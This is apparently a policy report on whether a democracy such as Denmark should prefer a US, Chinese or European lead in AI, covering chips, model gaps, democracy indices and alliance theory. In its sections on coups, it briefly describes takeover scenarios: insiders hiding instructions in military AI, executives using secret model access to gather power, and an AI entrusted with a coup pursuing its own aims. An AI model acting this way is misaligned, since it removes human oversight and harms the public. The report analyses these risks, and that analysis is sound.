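# Which power a democracy should want to lead in AI: the United States, China or Europe

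## The question, and where the three powers stand in AI

The United States and China build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and most other countries buy, rent or download theirs from one of the two. The two countries are competing to build and deploy the best systems first, in what is usually called the AI race. For years American officials and company heads told other democracies that they should want the United States to win because China is authoritarian, meaning that its citizens cannot remove the government in a free election and no court, newspaper or parliament can restrain it. They assumed that the United States would stay a democracy and keep treating its allies as allies. American threats against allied countries and doubts about the health of American democracy have weakened both assumptions. Some people in those countries now ask whether they should still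 want an American lead, or a Chinese or European one instead.

A Danish minister choosing AI for the tax office, the hospitals and the armed forces could buy from American companies, which sell the best models but keep them on their own computers and give customers access over the internet. Chinese companies offer somewhat weaker models that Denmark could download and run on its own machines. The minister could also look for a European supplier. A Canadian minister has much the same options. In this report, a "choosing democracy" is a democratic country, other than the United States, that has to decide whose lead in AI to prefer and support.

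### What "prefer" can mean

The minister might simply hope that one power leads. That hope is a judgment about which future would be better, and it doesn't commit Denmark to anything.

Helping one side requires some sacrifice and changes the outcome a little, unlike only hoping that side will lead. A government helps when it invests in one side's companies, hosts their data centers or joins in restrictions on the other side. This choice is acute for the Netherlands because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that Chinese chip factories need. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research firm Rhodium Group, describes a bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, that would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop servicing such machines in China. If the Dutch government complied, it would be helping the United States lead, even if it privately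 hoped for a different outcome.

A country depends on a foreign AI system if losing it would disrupt the country's services. Denmark, for example, depends on one if its hospitals would work badly the morning after they lost it.

A government can want a power to lead in one of these three senses but not in the others. A Danish minister can consistently hope that the United States stays ahead, decline to help because the American lead already looks large enough, and run a Chinese model in Danish hospitals because nobody abroad can switch it off. Much of the public argument goes wrong by treating a reason for one sense as a reason for another. China's authoritarianism is a reason to hope that China does not lead, but it gives a Danish hospital little reason to rely on a model that Washington can cut off, as it did with Anthropic's newest models in June 2026.

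### Models, compute and controls

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so a frontier model can become ordinary within a year. A country's lead is the amount of time by which its best systems are ahead of another country's, which analysts usually measure in months.

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialized chips, that companies use to train and run AI models. Training happens once per model and needs an enormous number of chips working together. Running the finished model, called inference, needs chips for every question a user asks. McGuire estimates in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018.

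That is why Washington chose to withhold chips. Export controls are government rules that forbid or license the sale of goods, software or access to foreigners. In October 2022 the United States banned the sale to China of AI chips as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 product. With its allies it also restricted sales of the machines that make advanced chips, and in December 2024 it added the fast memory that such chips need. In December 2025 the Trump administration loosened the controls, announcing that it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which McGuire calls the most powerful AI chip ever approved for export there. By November 2026 Washington was tightening them again, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

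The maker of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run it without permission. The maker cannot then withdraw the model or stop users from removing its safeguards. The leading Chinese companies have mostly released their models as open-weight, while the leading American ones keep theirs closed.

### How the question arose

American alarm about Chinese AI dates from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan for the country to become a world leader in the field by 2030. By the early 2020s, officials in Washington were discussing a stronger claim, that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, might arrive soon and suddenly. On this view, the first country to have AGI would gain a decisive advantage, a technological lead so large that no other country could resist it.

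Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, gave the idea its best-known democratic form in an essay of October 2024. He argued that allied democracies should pull ahead together, keep key chips from their rivals, and then offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits in return for reform. A few months later, he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, that if the two countries are level, neither can risk slowing down for safety, but if the United States is two years ahead, it can spend six months making its systems safe and still lead. Export controls, he argued, produce such a lead without requiring American companies to go faster. Amodei allowed that the plan "may be futile". Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is more definite, and urges the United States and its allies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

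Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns on AI risk, answered in the same month as the essay that nobody can win such a race safely, because no one knows how to keep a system far more capable than people under control. On this view, the first country to build one would also be the first to lose control, with AI systems acting against human wishes and humans no longer able to correct or stop them. It would therefore hardly matter which country that was. Tegmark and Amodei disagree less about the danger than about what the leading country would do with its spare time. Amodei's plan works only if that country actually stops and uses its six months, and being ahead does not force it to.

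Neither of them asked whether the leader should be American, but people outside the United States began to ask in 2025. The usual defense of an American lead is that the American government answers to its voters, so public opinion will shape how it uses powerful AI. Critics object that a Dane or an Indonesian has no vote there, and so has more reason to study how each country treats foreigners. The American record includes many wars far from home. Defenders reply that China may have been restrained abroad only because it was weak, so its conduct so far is a poor guide to what it would do with a large lead. That is a fair point, but the United States hasn't had such a lead either, and there is no guarantee that it will still be a working democracy when it gets one.

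### Who promoted the race

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, traces how American technology companies promoted the idea of a race and what they wanted from it. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, cited China when they pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget. Over the same period Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million.

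AI companies and investors have also used the argument against regulation. When California considered a law in 2024 requiring safety tests on powerful models, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the law would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and linked every request to it, including one for looser copyright rules. A political fund that Andreessen Horowitz launched with OpenAI's Greg Brockman has raised over $100 million to back candidates who favor the industry.

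What should a minister in Copenhagen make of this? An interested party can be right, and some of these people plainly believe what they say. But the same premise has supported opposite demands. Anthropic invokes the race to ask for tighter export controls, as Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reported in July. Nvidia invokes it to ask for looser ones, on the theory that America wins when the world runs on American chips. A premise that serves whoever picks it up deserves an independent check. (Transformer has a connection of its own to declare, and declares it: its main funder also paid for some of the research groups that shaped the Biden administration's chip policy, which the article criticizes.)

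The evidence on whether China is racing to build AGI is mixed. Its most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading AI through industry and public services and does not mention AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI, and Beijing has made no concerted effort to gather the country's chips in one place, which a state sprint for AGI would require. But the founders of leading Chinese AI companies say they are pursuing AGI. Goujon and colleagues cite a July 2026 memo in which the founder of Zhipu AI, one of these companies, recommitted it to that goal. They also expect Beijing to care more about the frontier since April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected partners Mythos, a model that finds and exploits unknown software flaws by itself.

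So the commercial rivalry is real, but there is little evidence that the Chinese government is sprinting toward decisive advantage. This matters most for how allies help the United States. If China were sprinting, there would be a case for backing the United States at once and negotiating terms later, but without a sprint, allies have time to ask for terms first.

### How far apart the models are

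Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into a single score for each model. Since 2023, every model to set a new high score has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Goujon and colleagues, using the same index, put the smallest gap at three months.

Newspapers tend to report the gap as a percentage, which is much less informative. In April 2026 Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7 percent between the top American and Chinese models, from Stanford University's annual AI Index. In July ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) relayed a figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, whose average over the previous year had been 10 to 15 percent. In October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave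 around 3 percent, "the lowest on record". Stanford had already found 2.7 percent, so these figures are not on the same scale. A small percentage can also represent a large difference. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been eight points behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's index. That is about 5 percent of the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about 152, but it is also about four months of progress, or roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

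The gap was probably near its narrowest in the summer of 2026. In July the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranked third in the world, according to Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the agency that the gap was "narrow and fragile". In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all access to computing overseas. A nine-month gap would be longer than China's average since 2023 but well within the range for that period.

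Losing access abroad would hurt Chinese companies badly because their own efficiency gains only partly explain how they have stayed close to the frontier with far less compute than their American rivals. Moonshot, for example, reports a technique that makes training about 25 percent more efficient for under 2 percent more computing. But Chinese companies also rent chips in foreign data centers, smuggle chips in, and practice distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carried a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output for distillation. Goujon and colleagues concede that outsiders cannot yet tell how much of China's progress depends on American inputs. That may become clear soon, since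 Washington is moving against the rented chips and distillation at the same time.

### Chips, money and electricity

The American advantage in compute is much larger than the one in models. The most quoted figure is that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 4 percent as much computing power in 2026 as Nvidia, its American counterpart. Epoch AI gets there in two steps. Huawei will make some 1.5 million AI chips against Nvidia's 5.9 million, about one for every four. Each Huawei chip does on paper around a seventh of the work of an Nvidia chip. To put everything in one unit, Epoch counts in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022:

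880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8 percent

The share is 6 percent at the top of Epoch's uncertainty range. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory placed right beside the processor), which China cannot yet make in large quantities. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

McGuire had reached the same 4 percent a year earlier by a different method, using the two companies' published product plans. That figure comes from his generous case, in which Huawei makes two million chips in 2026, even though he wants to keep the export controls and so might be suspected of underestimating Huawei. His middle case gives under 3 percent.

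The 25-to-one ratio compares one year's production at two companies, not the computing power of two countries. American firms also use chips that Google and Amazon design, and China also has foreign chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has a better figure for the countries. Of all AI compute since 2022, 72 percent ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a ratio of about seven to one. Smuggling accounts for some of the difference between the two ratios. Epoch's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, though the true number could be less than half that or more than double.

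In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* used satellite images and company disclosures to estimate the capacity of a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI. It estimated that the site holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Huawei site draws 170 megawatts for its computers and cost about $6.4 billion. Epoch expects it to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

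Chinese companies are adapting to the shortage. TechNode (2026) reported in September that DeepSeek, another leading Chinese AI company, plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newest chips in Inner Mongolia. It intends to run its models on them and does not currently plan to use them for training. The order equals about half of the chips of that type that Huawei can make in 2026, which Epoch's middle estimate puts at about 320,000.

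The United States leads in spending as well as chips. Goujon and colleagues found that American AI firms spent five times as much on data centers as Chinese ones in 2022 and 2023, and that the ratio had reached ten to one by 2025. Caixin Global, citing the Stanford index, puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they have less to reinvest.

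China is clearly ahead only in electricity. Goujon and colleagues calculate that by 2030 it will have spare power for 280 gigawatts of data centers, more than twice the American figure. Chinese AI hardware needs about 2.5 times as much energy for the same work, which reduces the useful amount to roughly 110 gigawatts. That would still be enough to match American computing power if China had the chips, which for now it does not. Trivium China (2025), a research firm, noted that local governments were subsidizing up to half the power bills of some large data centers after technology companies complained about the cost of running domestic chips. *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*, from the Australian research institute ASPI, adds that data centers use only 1.68 percent of China's electricity and that generating power does not by itself produce usable computing capacity.

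According to Euronews' *US vs China* (2026), the European Union lacks the chips, infrastructure and homegrown models to compete with the United States or China on equal terms.

### A lead in models and a lead in use

All of this concerns who can build the best model, but a country gets richer or stronger from AI when its factories, offices and armies use it. The country that builds the best models may not be the one that uses AI best. Even Anthropic, which ranks model capability first, treats adoption at home and distribution abroad as separate areas of competition. It grants that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them cheaply around the world.

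China's AI+ Initiative aims for AI to reach 70 percent penetration across the economy by 2027, a target that Goujon and colleagues consider vague but telling. Their study scores eight layers of the technology, from minerals to software. It finds that the United States and its partners lead in chips, cloud computing and applications, while China dominates in raw materials and in devices such as drones and industrial robots, through which AI acts in the physical world. China's open-weight models have also spread widely abroad. In 2025 they made up 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, compared with 31 percent for American models. American companies use Chinese models too. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase nearly halved its AI spending, in part by sending its engineers' routine requests to them.

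It is not clear that China is winning on use. Download counts don't measure how much work is done with a model, and Anthropic maintains that businesses still adopt Chinese open-weight models less than closed ones, although it sells closed models itself. The chip shortage limits use as well as training, because an AI agent that works on a task for hours needs data-center chips the whole time. If China cannot train at the American scale, it may also be unable to serve its own economy at the scale the AI+ target implies.

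The value of a lead in models also depends on the job. Mythos is the clearest case where a few months' lead matters. Until China has a model as good, Chinese organizations cannot find and repair the flaws that Mythos can find in their software, which Zhou Hongyi, head of the Chinese security firm 360, called "one-way transparency". A seven-month lag could therefore matter a great deal to the people who defend Denmark's military networks, but it would matter much less to the Danish tax office, which may well need more than seven months to buy and install any model.

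## Compare how each power is governed at home

A country's system of government determines who commands its AI, who can overrule that person, and how soon the rest of the world hears about a mistake. If one official can order an AI system to break into Danish computer networks, Danes have an interest in whether a court or parliament could cancel the order.

Other governments need to hear about accidents in the country that leads in AI. On 3 January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new pneumonia, and other governments lost time they could have used to prepare for COVID-19. Staff at a Chinese laboratory who saw an AI system behaving dangerously would have similar reasons to keep quiet. American AI companies are secretive too, but an employee who talks to a newspaper usually risks being fired or sued rather than reprimanded by the police.

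A government that answers to its own citizens may still treat other countries badly, so conduct abroad needs a separate comparison. But a government that nobody at home can restrain is unlikely to accept restraint from a foreign government such as Denmark's.

### Why repression has needed people

Governments depend on police, soldiers and intelligence officers to rule. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could slowly erode human influence, describes two ways this dependence protects everyone else. A government cannot treat its enforcers, or the people they come from, too badly, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Citizens can also threaten to revolt, which forces governments to respond to them. A government with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would need fewer enforcers and could stop unrest before it grew, so both protections would weaken.

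A government's dependence on soldiers and police to suppress protests gives people real but unreliable protection. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government past armed police who did not fire, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. In Beijing in May of that year, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Group Army against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The Chinese government jailed Xu and gave the 38th a new commander. On the night of 3 June, the 38th fought its way into the city from the west and did much of the killing in a crackdown that left at least hundreds of people dead.

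Reluctant soldiers protect democracies too. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, the troops he sent to parliament moved slowly enough for its members to get inside and vote the decree down. The court that later removed him from office partly credited the soldiers' passivity for this. Machines that simply obeyed would not have hesitated in any of the three cities.

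### What China did in Xinjiang

The Chinese government has gone furthest in using software for mass repression. From 2017 it detained perhaps a million people or more in Xinjiang, the western region where most of the country's Uyghurs live. Most of the detainees were Uyghurs or members of other Muslim minorities, and most never had a trial. Police relied on the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which pooled data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits and flagged people to investigate. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the officers' phone app in 2019 and found that it treated people as suspicious for using too much electricity or avoiding their own front door.

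Chinese documents that reached the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in the same year report that the platform picked out 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to the camps and placed another 706 in criminal detention. In 2022 the United Nations human rights office concluded that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity. The Chinese government describes the camps as vocational schools and says that every trainee had graduated by the end of 2019.

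The software selected suspects, but people did nearly everything else. Xinjiang advertised more than 90,000 police and security jobs in about a year. In late 2017 the party sent over a million officials to stay in the homes of Muslim families, roughly one official for every dozen Uyghurs. At that ratio the whole of China would need well over 100 million officials, more than the party has members. The government was willing to do this to one region, but it probably lacked the people to do it everywhere. AI that watched, questioned and reported as well as a human official would remove that limit.

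There are some good objections to this argument. A ruler who replaced 100,000 police officers with software would still depend on the engineers who maintained it, although a few hundred engineers are much easier to pay and watch. A model could also refuse an order, but whoever trains it has a lot of influence over what it refuses. It is also hard to use the argument only against China, because the Communist Party has held power since 1949 with human enforcers. AI may add less to its security than to that of an elected leader who wants to stay in office and fears that the army will not help.

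### What the democracy indices show

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts on each country, typically five or more per question, to rate specific features of its politics. It combines their ratings into indices from 0 to 1. Its liberal democracy index covers elections, civil liberties and the power of courts and the legislature to check the government. Freedom House, an American nonprofit, gives up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties. Its outside analysts propose the scores and then settle them with expert advisers and staff, according to Global Democracy Coalition's *Freedom in the World Report 2026* (2026).

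The scores below describe 2025. They come from Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, and from Freedom House's *Countries and Territories*.

| Country | Liberal democracy, 0 to 1 (V-Dem) | Freedom, 0 to 100 (Freedom House) |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 0.88 | 97 |
| France | 0.80 | 89 |
| Germany | 0.78 | 95 |
| Italy | 0.64 | 87 |
| Poland | 0.64 | 82 |
| United States | 0.57 | 81 |
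| Hungary | 0.32 | 65 |
| China | 0.04 | 9 |

China ranks 171st of 179 countries on V-Dem's index. Freedom House gives it minus 2 for political rights. The score can fall below zero because Freedom House deducts points from a government that deliberately changes the ethnic make-up of a territory. It scores Tibet separately, at 0 out of 100.

The United States scores closer to Denmark than to China on both the V-Dem and Freedom House scales, but the two organizations disagree about how fast it is declining. On V-Dem's index it fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in one year, the largest drop in American records going back to 1789, and went from 20th place to 51st. Freedom House lowered its score by only three points, from 84 to 81. The results differ partly because V-Dem's index depends heavily on checks on the executive, where most of the damage occurred, while Freedom House spreads its points over many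 questions. V-Dem also gives a range of 0.51 to 0.62 for the American score, so the country's exact rank means little. Democracy Without Borders noted that over 20 years the American score at Freedom House has fallen by 12 points and the European Union average by four.

Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators published a commentary in the same report as the scores, complaining of "inflated language" and of conclusions that overstate the global decline. They stand behind the data and call the American drop "the big story", so their criticism is not a reason to doubt the American figure. But they warn against projecting the trend forward. Another year like 2025 would bring the United States to 0.39, not far above Hungary, but nothing in the data shows that such a year is coming.

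The indices omit much that matters to a minister choosing between AI suppliers. A country would get the same score whether its army or five private companies owned its best models. The indices also don't cover what a government does to people outside its territory. They measure how free a country was last December, but not how easily it could recover its freedom after losing it.

### How well the American checks are holding

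Congress has weakened most. V-Dem's measure of legislative constraints on the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in 2025, its lowest level in over a century. Nord and colleagues count 225 executive orders that year against 49 laws, nearly all of them minor. Experts' rating of whether Congress would investigate illegal conduct by the executive fell from 3.7 to 2.3 on a four-point scale between 2023 and 2025, which is more worrying for AI. President Trump also dismissed the internal watchdogs, known as inspectors general, of at least 17 agencies. The inspectors general would have been expected to find out if an American agency began using AI to monitor the president's opponents.

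The courts' score has fallen less, from 0.90 to 0.84. Opponents have filed more than 600 lawsuits against the administration and won some important ones. But when the Supreme Court ruled against Trump's tariffs in early 2026, the president imposed a new 10 percent global tariff under a different law. Courts can forbid a particular act, but they work slowly compared with software, and a determined president can look for another legal route.

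V-Dem found no decline in American elections, but its experts rate elections only in years that have one, so its 2025 figures are still based on the 2024 vote. The next edition will be the first to include the midterms of November 2026. Since 2020, about 40 percent of the country's election officials have left their jobs. Trump tried to change voting rules by executive order, and federal courts have blocked many of the provisions.

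China has no checks on its leaders comparable to America's. In 2018 its legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency by 2,958 votes to two. The army belongs to the Communist Party, and judges answer to it. American institutions are getting worse, but they started out much better, and a president who ignores them still faces some consequences.

### Private companies and the risk of a coup

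The companies that own American AI are another possible check on a president, who would need their cooperation to use the best models against American citizens. Their employees can object, resign or talk to reporters. In a January 2026 essay, summarized in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that democracies use AI for defense in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He lists four tools that autocracies could use against their own people: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalized propaganda and AI strategic advisers.

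Companies probably could not hold that line against a determined government. Washington made Anthropic withdraw its newest models in June 2026, and a government that can take a model off the market can pressure its maker in other ways. The companies are also a danger in their own right, as Amodei concedes. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes the same essay, in which he calls it "somewhat awkward" to discuss this risk as the head of an AI company. Nobody elected these executives, and most citizens have no way to remove them.

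In the past, anyone trying to seize power had to recruit officers, officials and broadcasters, any of whom could refuse or inform. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use models internally before releasing them, describes how AI could make most of these people unnecessary. In its scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next model. Nobody else knows what the model can do or what the group asks of it, and over time the group uses it to gather power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes similar risks in an army that runs on AI. Insiders at the company that built the army's systems could hide instructions in them, a foreign enemy could hack them, or a sitting president could use them to take power in violation of the constitution, known as a self-coup.

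A comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out a further risk to everyone, including the plotters. People who seize power through AI have to trust it with the job and can't easily bring in other people to monitor it. If the system has aims of its own, this gives it an excellent opportunity to pursue them.

Other countries face these dangers too, but a coup would change more in the United States. A small group already controls the Chinese state, and a coup in Beijing would replace it with another. A successful coup in Washington would give control of the world's most capable AI to people voters could not remove, and an American lead in AI increases what they would gain. Anyone who prefers an American lead because the United States is a democracy therefore has reason to ask for safeguards inside American companies and the American armed forces, which China hawks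 have seldom considered.

### The forum debate of 2025

In 2025 a LessWrong user who was neither American nor Chinese posted *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, asking why so many people took for granted that AGI would be worse under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) than under the US government (USG). The user assumed for the sake of argument that AGI would serve the interests of whichever state built it, and asked what life would then be like for a citizen of neither country.

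The most persuasive argument for the United States was that its voters can replace a government that handles AGI badly. Americans will hold several elections while AGI arrives and transforms their economy, but the Chinese may have no chance to change their government before the people in charge become impossible to remove. This argument doesn't require American leaders to be wise or kind, so it still held even though people in the thread had a low opinion of Trump. One skeptic conceded that the best argument for America was that someone more ethical would replace Trump within four years.

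Other commenters relied on American culture, especially on engineers and managers who would dismiss a president's demands. The skeptics had the stronger argument. One replied that both governments will take control of AI projects once the systems matter enough for national power, just as no government would have left the atomic bomb to a private firm. The outcome then depends on how the state behaves. For foreigners, it also matters whether the state cares about them, and the skeptic saw no sign that Trump did.

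A defender of China's system argued that it has its own checks. In this view, the masses force the party back on track if a leader becomes an unpopular dictator, and Chinese tradition has long held that an oppressive ruler loses the right to rule. Recent history gives this argument some support, as the government abandoned its strict COVID-19 controls within weeks of street protests in November 2022. But AI surveillance would weaken public protest as a check, whereas elections would still take place on schedule as long as the government allowed them.

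Two commenters in the thread also disagreed about which government would share the wealth from AGI more fairly. One expected the Communist Party to do so, since decades of American growth had mostly enriched the rich. The other answered that Xi Jinping opposes what he calls "welfarism" and prefers to spend on industry, while American voters would probably demand a share if AI took their jobs. Neither explained why people in other countries would receive anything from either government.

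Perhaps the most useful reply was that hardly anyone ever gets to choose between American AGI and Chinese AGI. A policy can usually change only whether China reaches AGI six to 12 months after the United States or three to six months after. The case for helping Washington then depends on how much a few extra months matter, and the moral difference between the two governments is only one part of that.

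### If the Communist Party stayed in charge for good

Some supporters of an American lead think that life under permanent Chinese dominance might be fairly good for most people. Governments police speech because they fear losing power, so a party that AI had made impossible to overthrow would have less reason to do so. AI could also plan an economy without repeating disasters such as the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign that caused a famine. If there were enough wealth for everyone, average welfare could be high.

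The party is unlikely to relax its control, though, since authoritarian governments have rarely done so because they felt safe. Freedom of speech is also worth little if it can never change anything. The hopeful case also relies on the ugly argument that persecuting minorities, who would include the six million Danes, would hardly affect the average because nearly everyone in a very large Chinese-led future would be culturally Han Chinese.

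The larger worry is that moral progress would stop. People who argued against slavery, or for votes for women, began as unpopular minorities in societies that let them keep talking. If one party had the final say on every moral question for centuries, its present mistakes could last as long as its rule. People in the field call it lock-in when whoever holds power can keep it for a very long time.

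Taiwan shares much of China's cultural heritage and scores 0.70 on V-Dem's index, well above the United States, so the problem is China's system of government, not Chinese culture. A permanent American dictatorship would be objectionable for the same reason. Free societies also produce many terrible ideas, and an American government that could never lose office might lock in some of them.

### Are some autocracies easier to undo?

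In a well-known 1979 article in the magazine Commentary, Jeane Kirkpatrick, a political scientist who later became Ronald Reagan's ambassador to the United Nations, distinguished traditional autocrats, such as the Shah of Iran, from revolutionary communist governments. She argued that traditional autocrats mostly leave religion, property and family life alone, so the makings of a democracy survive under them, while communist governments try to remake all of society and leave nothing to build on. She observed that some right-wing autocracies had become democracies but that no communist country ever had.

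Kirkpatrick's claim failed as a general rule. Ten years after she made it, communist governments began to fall across eastern Europe. Estonia, a Soviet republic when she wrote, now has the fifth-highest score in the world on V-Dem's index, at 0.84. Czechia (0.79) and Poland (0.64) also score above the United States. She was right about some of the right-wing cases, since South Korea (0.74) and Chile (0.78) became democracies, but Saudi Arabia, a traditional autocracy, scores 0.05.

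Communist governments that won power with their own armies have tended to last longer than those that depended on Soviet troops. China, Vietnam and Cuba are still one-party states and score between 0.04 and 0.10. The governments of Poland, Czechoslovakia and East Germany collapsed once Mikhail Gorbachev made clear that Soviet troops would not intervene. The Soviet Union is an exception, because it had its own revolution and army and fell anyway, although Russia's score is now back down to 0.06.

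The events after 1989 suggest that an autocracy's ideology matters less than whether armed people will keep defending it. That is worrying in China's case, because the party has commanded its own army throughout. It is also worrying for any autocracy defended by machines, whatever its ideology, because its people could not escape it the way Poles and East Germans did.

If the United States became an autocracy, it would do so by another route, with an elected leader dismantling the checks from inside. Nord and colleagues report that about 70 percent of such democratic declines in the current worldwide wave have been reversed, usually around the first election after the decline began. But all of those reversals happened in countries where people, rather than AI, still did the policing.

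### A two-state example

A small model shows how much could depend on that. Suppose that a country is always either a democracy or an autocracy. Each year a democracy breaks down with probability b, and an autocracy recovers with probability r. In the long run the moves in each direction must balance, which gives

share of time under democracy = r ÷ (b + r)

Suppose a country's democracy breaks down at a rate (b) of 2 percent, and its autocracy gives way to democracy at a rate (r) of 3 percent. The country then spends 3 ÷ 5, or 60 percent, of its time as a democracy. Now suppose AI makes autocrats so hard to remove that r falls to 0.1 percent, while b stays the same. The share of time falls to 0.1 ÷ 2.1, or about 5 percent. These rates are illustrative.

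The long run may take centuries to arrive, so it helps to look at 50 years as well.

| | r = 3% | r = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of an autocracy | 33 years | 1,000 years |
| Chance of democracy in year 50, starting as a democracy | 63% | 38% |
| Chance of democracy in year 50, starting as an autocracy | 55% | 3% |
| Long-run share of time under democracy | 60% | 5% |

At the higher recovery rate, how a country began has little effect on whether it is a democracy 50 years later. At the lower rate, a country that began as a democracy is about 12 times as likely to be one after 50 years as a country that did not. This is the section's best argument for preferring an American lead despite the events of 2025. If AI is about to make governments much harder to remove, it matters a great deal whether the leading country is a democracy when that happens.

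The real rate at which democracies break down may be lower than 2 percent a year. According to Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026), 76 of the 87 countries rated Free in 2005 have stayed Free. About 0.7 percent a year lost that rating, and losing it is milder than becoming an autocracy. The current American risk could well be higher than the average.

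The model's weakest assumption is that AI would change only r. AI could also raise b by making coups easier, or lower b if democracies used it to catch plotters and protect elections. Since the long-run share depends only on the ratio of the two rates, cutting both by the same factor would leave the share at 60 percent. If r stays at 0.1 percent but b falls from 2 percent to 1, a country that starts as a democracy in the model has a 61 percent chance of being one in year 50, almost as high as before AI. Americans can decide most of what would lower b in the United States, such as whether Congress investigates and whether soldiers may refuse illegal orders.

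## Compare how each power treats other countries

A Danish minister who hears that China is authoritarian can reasonably ask how that affects Denmark. Vietnam is also a one-party state, but few Danes worry about it. The United States was a democracy when it helped overthrow Iran's elected prime minister in 1953 and when it invaded Iraq in 2003.

Whether a power is a democracy has some bearing on how it treats other countries. Established democracies have almost never gone to war with one another, though political scientists still argue about why. Opposition at home also makes some threats harder to carry out. While President Trump was refusing to rule out taking Greenland from Denmark by force, members of both parties in Congress objected publicly, and a YouGov poll found that 8 percent of Americans supported an invasion and 73 percent opposed one. By contrast, China's legislature approved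 the possible use of force against Taiwan in 2005 by 2,896 votes to none. These are only reasons to expect certain conduct, but a minister can also check how both countries have behaved.

### Walt's four criteria

Many scholars have assumed that countries ally against whichever state is strongest. Others expected weaker countries to join the strongest side, which they called bandwagoning. In *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988), the American political scientist Stephen Walt checked both ideas against the alliances of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan and found that neither worked well. Countries ally against the state that threatens them most, which may not be the strongest. In Walt's account, which he called balance-of-threat theory, four things make a state threatening:

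- total power, meaning its population, economy, technology and armed forces taken together
- distance, since a nearby state can usually do more harm than a remote one
- offensive capability, meaning forces suited to attacking other countries or seizing their territory
- perceived intentions, meaning how aggressive other governments believe it to be

The theory explains why Denmark sided with the United States after the Second World War. In 1950 the United States produced about 40 percent of the world's output, compared with the Soviet Union's 13.5 percent, and it had the better navy, air force and nuclear arsenal. Western Europe still allied with the stronger power because the Soviet army was next door and had just helped to install communist governments across eastern Europe.

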